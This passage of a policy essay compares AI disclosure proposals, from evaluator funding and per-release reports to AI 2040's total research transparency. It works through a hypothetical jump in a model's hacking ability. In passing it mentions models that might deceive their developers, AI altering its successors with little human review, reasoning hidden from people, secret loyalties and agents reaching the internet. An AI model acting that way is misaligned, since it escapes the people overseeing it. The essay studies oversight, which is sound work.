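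| US centre | Unreleased models, often without safeguards | Answers to the administration | Taxpayers | The government decides, and publication has stopped |
| UK institute | Unreleased models and some internal documents | Relies on companies and on Washington | Taxpayers | Selected results |
| Employees | Whatever their work shows them | Rely on the company for their careers | The company | Some may report to officials, but SB 53 doesn't protect leaks to the press |

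METR's donors have made it less dependent on the companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, and it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. But it can't do its work unless companies give it access, so they have some power over it even when they don't pay it.

Faculty, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business, and since December 2025 has run a joint business group with Faculty's owner, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody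 has settled how to fund this work and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how honestly they report. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some readings retaken. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the plants cut their pollution.

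The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. Random assignment and pooled funding would be fairly easy to copy in AI, once there are enough qualified evaluators. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two competent teams could reasonably disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test.

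Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposes that governments license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, thinks that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue would be tempted to approve everything. The FRONTIER Act in Congress includes these organisations. The two laws Newsom signed in September create a framework for them and a state registry of AI auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws. Illinois's compulsory audits will also create work for these auditors.

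A licence would let the state remove a careless evaluator. But Fathom describes its plan as a marketplace, in which developers would presumably still choose among the licensed organisations. An evaluator known for harsh verdicts could then lose business to a more lenient one, so evaluators would have much the same reason to go easy on clients as Gujarat's auditors had before the experiment.

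## How much more should be disclosed, and at what cost?

Proposals for further disclosure range from legally requiring roughly what the leading developers already publish to letting anyone read nearly all of their research as it happens. Those in between would give outsiders more information, or give it to them sooner, while keeping some details from the public.

### A report with each release

In July 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* outlined a law that a state or Congress could adopt. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and certify that they were complying with them. They would also have to publish a system card whenever they deployed a new model or added a substantial new capability to an existing one. An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but developers would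 have 30 days to correct them.

The proposal covers only two kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and a model doing significant harm by acting against the intentions of its developer and users. So it wouldn't cover a criminal using a model to hack a power company. SB 53 has since gone further by requiring incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use.

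Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues for light rules because methods of testing models go out of date within months. It concedes that leading developers already do much of what it proposes. A law would stop them from withdrawing these disclosures later, which matters because many companies have weakened their voluntary promises. Making it illegal to lie about compliance would also help employees who report such lies, since existing whistleblower laws often protect people who report illegal conduct. But readers would learn little new about a careful company.

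Anthropic's proposal would let developers redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything whose disclosure would endanger the public or the model's security, as long as they identify each omission and briefly justify it. Redaction is the simplest way to address the worry that disclosure helps attackers and competitors, but readers can't judge whether a redacted passage mattered, and "confidential business information" is a very broad category.

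### An announcement when a new ability appears

The public would learn some things much earlier under four measures that Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in TIME in October 2024. Under one, a developer would inform the public when it first observes a "novel and major capability", using its own safety plan to decide what counts. The government's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, could make the announcement without naming the company.

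Developers would also publish their safety cases and the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They could redact the safety cases, which would not need a regulator's approval. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted scientists and the public to be able to find mistakes in a developer's reasoning before anyone relied on it. The two also proposed protecting whistleblowers, starting from the rules in SB 1047.

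Announcing that a model can find flaws in widely used software, without revealing where they are, seems likely to help defenders more than attackers, unless the model itself is poorly protected. Criminals would learn that such flaws exist, and spies would learn that the model is worth stealing. But the people who run computer networks can bring their updates forward within days, whereas a criminal without access to the model may have to wait months for something comparable.

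Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and publish the details later, once the flaw is repaired or a deadline has passed. The delay protects users, but it also keeps outsiders from learning about the flaw when the information is most useful. A developer that could choose the length of the delay would often have a reason to extend it, so any rule that allows a delay should set a fixed end date.

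Withholding the developer's name would spare it some embarrassment and hide its progress from rivals, but a hospital that used models from three companies wouldn't know which one to question. With so few frontier developers, people would also guess which one it was and might blame the wrong one.

A developer could avoid the announcement by writing a vague safety plan. Many existing plans are vague, so the companies with the weakest plans might have the least to announce.

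### Regular reports on internal models

Charnock and colleagues would have developers report on the models that do sensitive work inside the company. A report would be due whenever that use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Their list has 15 questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. They recommend starting with four that they think would be useful at little cost:

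- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards does it apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about human review could be especially useful. If the share of changes that experts review fell from 90% to 10% in a year, outsiders would know that AI was altering its successors with much less supervision. But a company could raise this share by having experts approve many trivial changes, so a regulator would also want to know which changes went unreviewed.

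Some of the answers would expose trade secrets. If a company disclosed the share of computing power it devotes to internal models, rivals might infer that it was preparing something new. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing approximate figures and general descriptions, and releasing some facts only after regulators have seen them. But summaries lose the detail that makes a warning useful. "Our internal models are better at hacking" could describe a slight improvement or another model like Mythos Preview.

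Publishing the same figures could make companies race. A developer that learned its rival had moved half its computing power to automated research might feel it had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would give figures like this only to regulators, or to assessors who had signed confidentiality agreements. This would avoid alarming rivals, but it would also keep the public from seeing that a race had begun.

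OpenAI already reports some information about its progress in automating research, and said in September 2026 that it would continue even if no rule required it to, while protecting its security and proprietary information. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that better indicators would be valuable. Secrecy also doesn't reliably prevent racing, because rivals that have no figures on a developer's progress may assume the worst and race.

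Another objection is that safety staff would spend their time on paperwork. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much work reporting would take, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. Later reports could reuse system cards and the confidential summaries that SB 53 already requires. A company could also write a short update when little had changed and a full report after a jump in its models' abilities. That would save a good deal of work, but it would let the company judge for itself whether anything important had changed.

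Companies may look less hard for problems if they have to publish what they find. They may also point to a competitor's weaker safeguards to argue that their own are good enough. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge both dangers. Confidential review reduces the embarrassment of disclosing problems, but it can't remove the risk that a regulator will find the company's practices inadequate.

A list of questions also can't ensure that the answers are true. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false report would leave a record that others could later use against them. This seems too optimistic, since the record deters a company only if somebody is likely to discover the truth. However, they also want stronger outside oversight alongside the reports.

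Better technology might eventually let outsiders confirm some claims about how a company used its chips without learning its secrets. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that the US government's AI testing centre lead a consortium with industry that would develop verification tools and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

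### Who should see the details?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tiered system of disclosure. Developers would tell only the government about their current and planned training runs, including the model's design, data and computing power. The government, other developers and independent experts would all receive safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. A developer would get this safety information from its rivals only if it contributed its own.

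That condition gives developers a reason to take part. But the two tiers overlap, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both a safeguard and a valuable training method. If a developer could choose the category, it could keep an awkward fact from independent experts by classifying it as a training detail. Three of the proposal's ten authors were at Google DeepMind when they wrote it, and the company has a commercial interest in keeping training methods from competitors.

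Confidential reports are probably the best way to handle information that is useful to a regulator but dangerous to publish. They work only if the recipient can protect them, understand them and act on them independently. Kolt and colleagues warn that governments will need time and talent to develop these abilities. An office that held the training plans of every leading company would also be an attractive target for foreign spies. And citizens would have to trust officials to recognise problems, though outsiders have often been the ones who noticed them.

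Some developers fear being punished for what they report. The Frontier Model Forum sets out the industry's case in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), arguing that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or new reporting duties. It wants compulsory reports to cover a narrow, precisely defined set of incidents, so that trivial reports don't bury the serious ones. Companies would share near misses and early warnings voluntarily. The forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports.

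Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information with one another, which recipients may use only to improve safety and security. The forum says the agreement led to concrete improvements at member companies in its first year, but gives no examples.

Requiring a brief notice quickly and a full report later would fairly easily address the worry about deadlines. The case for leaving early warnings to voluntary channels is much weaker. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May 2026, and the forum would let a company decide whether to share that kind of early warning. The forum's members are also the companies that would have to file the reports, so they benefit from a narrow definition.

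Protected reporting could reduce the fear of punishment without making reports optional. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can avoid some penalties. An AI law could similarly bar a regulator from using a company's prompt and honest report as evidence against it, but still let the regulator prove a violation from other records.

Legally protecting companies for what they report would give up some accountability, because a company's own report may be the only evidence outsiders get. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company disclosed, and a broad protection might have weakened the case. A narrow protection would apply only to early reports and would not excuse a company that hid an incident or harmed someone through recklessness.

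### One jump in hacking ability under three proposals

Suppose a developer tests a new internal model on 1 March. It completes 60% of a set of simulated attacks on company networks, while the developer's best public model completes 20%. Staff begin using the new model for coding that day. The developer last reported on its internal models on 1 February and plans to release the new model on 1 September.

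| Proposal | What the public learns | What a regulator learns | What an outside auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Nothing until 1 September, and perhaps nothing about hacking then | The same as the public | The same as the public |
| Ball and Kokotajlo's measures | Around 1 March, that a developer has observed a major new hacking ability; also a redacted safety case | The same, plus the company's name if the government makes the announcement | The same as the public |
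| Charnock and colleagues' list | By 2 May, that internal models are much better at hacking than public ones, and roughly how the company safeguards them | By 2 May, details such as how long the models work without human steering and how well the safeguards withstood testing | The same as the regulator, if the company shares its details with an auditor |

Under Anthropic's framework, the system card on 1 September has to cover only the two listed kinds of catastrophic risk. The company could leave out the 60% score if it treated hacking only as something criminals might do with the model. If it cancelled the release and kept the model for its own staff, it would never have to publish a card.

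Ball and Kokotajlo's announcement would be the most useful to a hospital's security team, which would have six months to prepare. But whether an announcement is required depends on how the developer defines a major new hacking ability in its safety plan. If the developer sets the threshold at completing 70% of the attacks, a model that completes 60% would not trigger an announcement.

The report that Charnock and colleagues propose could also arrive in early March, if the company decided that its use of internal models had changed significantly. If the company instead argued that its programmers were doing the same work with a better tool, the report would be due on 2 May, 90 days after the last one and 62 days after the test.

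A law could combine an immediate announcement with a confidential report to the regulator. Even then, nobody outside the company would have a right to test the model. An auditor would know that it had scored 60% on simulated networks, but not whether it could break into real ones.

### Nearly everything, to everyone

Kokotajlo later helped write a far more radical plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The scenario recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. A central part of the deal is "total research transparency".

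Companies would do all frontier research in data centres that both governments monitor. The public could immediately see almost all the algorithms, code, experiments and training runs, and anyone could pay to run experiments on partly trained models. In the worked example, outsiders could have watched the hacking score rise during training.

The companies would still protect the model weights, meaning the numbers that make up a trained model, along with some training data and a few other sensitive details. To make the weights hard to steal, the plan would limit the data leaving the research centres to about one megabyte per second and put a copy of all outgoing data in a free public database. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need about 12 days to copy out a model with a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte. The limit would give monitors time to notice a theft,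 but it wouldn't make theft impossible.

The plan compares this arrangement with three alternatives. The last column shows estimates of how much of the progress in AI algorithms would leak to secret projects.

| Arrangement | What outsiders see | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, immediately | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports from American and Chinese auditors | About 47% |
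| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors must stay on site and can't send information out | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No large-scale AI research takes place | Not applicable |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that "algorithmic progress" means reducing the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability, through better algorithms or better data. How much of it would leak depends on its form, because people can remember an idea for a better model design but can't easily carry away a huge dataset. The AI Futures Project estimated how much progress was of each kind and how much would leak under each arrangement. It describes the results as very rough best guesses, and says that its staff are not security experts and that it would welcome forecasts from people who are.

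The ranking is more believable than the numbers. Filtered transparency still leaks a lot because researchers, the main expected source of leaks in the plan, regularly leave the site.

The effects of the differences between these percentages would compound over time. RAND estimates that better algorithms are worth roughly a threefold increase in computing power every year. If a secret project received a constant share *s* of that progress, its gain after five years would be about 3^(5*s*), which is 40-fold under total transparency, 13-fold under filtered transparency and twofold under algorithmic security. The real gains should be smaller, because the plan also includes efforts to slow the discovery of new algorithms, but the calculation shows why openness could help a rival state so much.

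Secrecy also has drawbacks. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, identify 44 ways to steal research methods. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal a method. Protecting methods from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Companies would also have to divide information so that each employee knew only what the job required. That would make it more likely that nobody connects the warning signs, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

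The plan accepts the leaks because the AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could check a developer's safety case, and governments would not have to rely on experts employed by the companies they regulate. A public record of how each model was trained would also make secret loyalties much harder to hide.

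Openness might also reduce racing between companies. Each company now has a reason to develop models that reason in numbers people can't read, in case a competitor does it first. If each could see that nobody else was trying, it could safely hold back. It would also gain little by going ahead, because its competitors would immediately have the result too.

This works only as long as the agreement holds. In a reply to readers of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the planners put the chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50%. (They gave a secret project about a 10% chance of building AI better than top human experts without detection in that time.) After a collapse, many more companies and governments would know the best methods and the race could resume with more competitors, which is a serious weakness in a plan meant to make the race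 less dangerous.

Some people who fear that AI will cause human extinction want less disclosure. They point out that much of AI's progress came from researchers sharing their discoveries freely, and they would restrict publication to slow that progress. But if only the American and Chinese governments knew about a powerful new method, each could use it secretly, and independent scientists could not warn them that it was unsafe.

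The AI Futures Project concedes that total transparency could discourage companies from running tests that might embarrass them, because they could not hide the results. It also expects the leading companies and much of the US government to oppose the idea. Ajeya Cotra, who led METR's report on four developers, supports total transparency in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. She argues that evaluators would no longer need to justify every question in advance, and that researchers at rival companies could point out a violation as it happened. But she recognises that governments would have to force companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside audits.

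Ordinary users could lose privacy as well. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports telling the public how companies train their models, but objects that the plan would let governments read most of what people do with AI. It adds that the two governments would have no agreed way to settle disputes about what to ban. One of the planners replied that the plan would still work if far more AI use were kept private. That change would protect users better if both governments respected the limit on what they could read.

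Reactions to the plan don't divide neatly between AI companies and their critics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who disagreed with parts of the plan but loved its push for transparency. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario implausible. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is coming soon, but agrees that anyone who doesn't expect it should oppose a plan this burdensome.

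### Too weak, too early or too good for large companies?

Kokotajlo now thinks ordinary disclosure laws are worthwhile but far too weak. *AI 2040* includes an imaginary AI Transparency Act of 2027. He told a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that such a law would matter but wouldn't really change the situation, because the companies would still be racing. He is right that a developer could announce a dangerous new ability, publish an accurate report and carry on. The information makes a difference only if a government, customer or court is willing and able to respond.

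Others think new rules are premature. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe the libertarian writer Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation". He wants the government to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock themselves think governments should build their capacity to oversee AI now, because governments could act too late as well as too early.

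Thierer's view is more persuasive against rules about how to build AI than against disclosure rules, which can provide the evidence for deciding whether stricter rules are necessary. But disclosure rules can go out of date too. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to set clear standards for what companies publish, and warn that early choices can be hard to reverse. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores on two benchmarks, but acknowledge that these may soon be too easy for the best models. A law that named the benchmarks could leave companies reporting useless scores for years, so letting an agency choose and replace the benchmarks would be safer.

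Disclosure rules may also favour large companies, as one expert said of OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53. Anthropic would exempt small developers, and suggested a threshold of around $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital. If complying cost $5 million a year, a company just above the revenue threshold would spend about 5% of its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic, at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, would spend less than 0.01%. The exemption therefore protects start-ups but does less to help medium-sized competitors. A higher threshold would exempt those companies too, but it would also let more developers avoid disclosure.

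Anthropic also based its proposal on practices that it and other leading companies had already adopted, so the law would require fewer changes from them than from a newcomer. This doesn't show that the company wanted to hold back competitors, since a proposal based on existing practice is also easier to carry out. Total research transparency would instead help newcomers, because the leading companies would have to publish the methods that keep them ahead.
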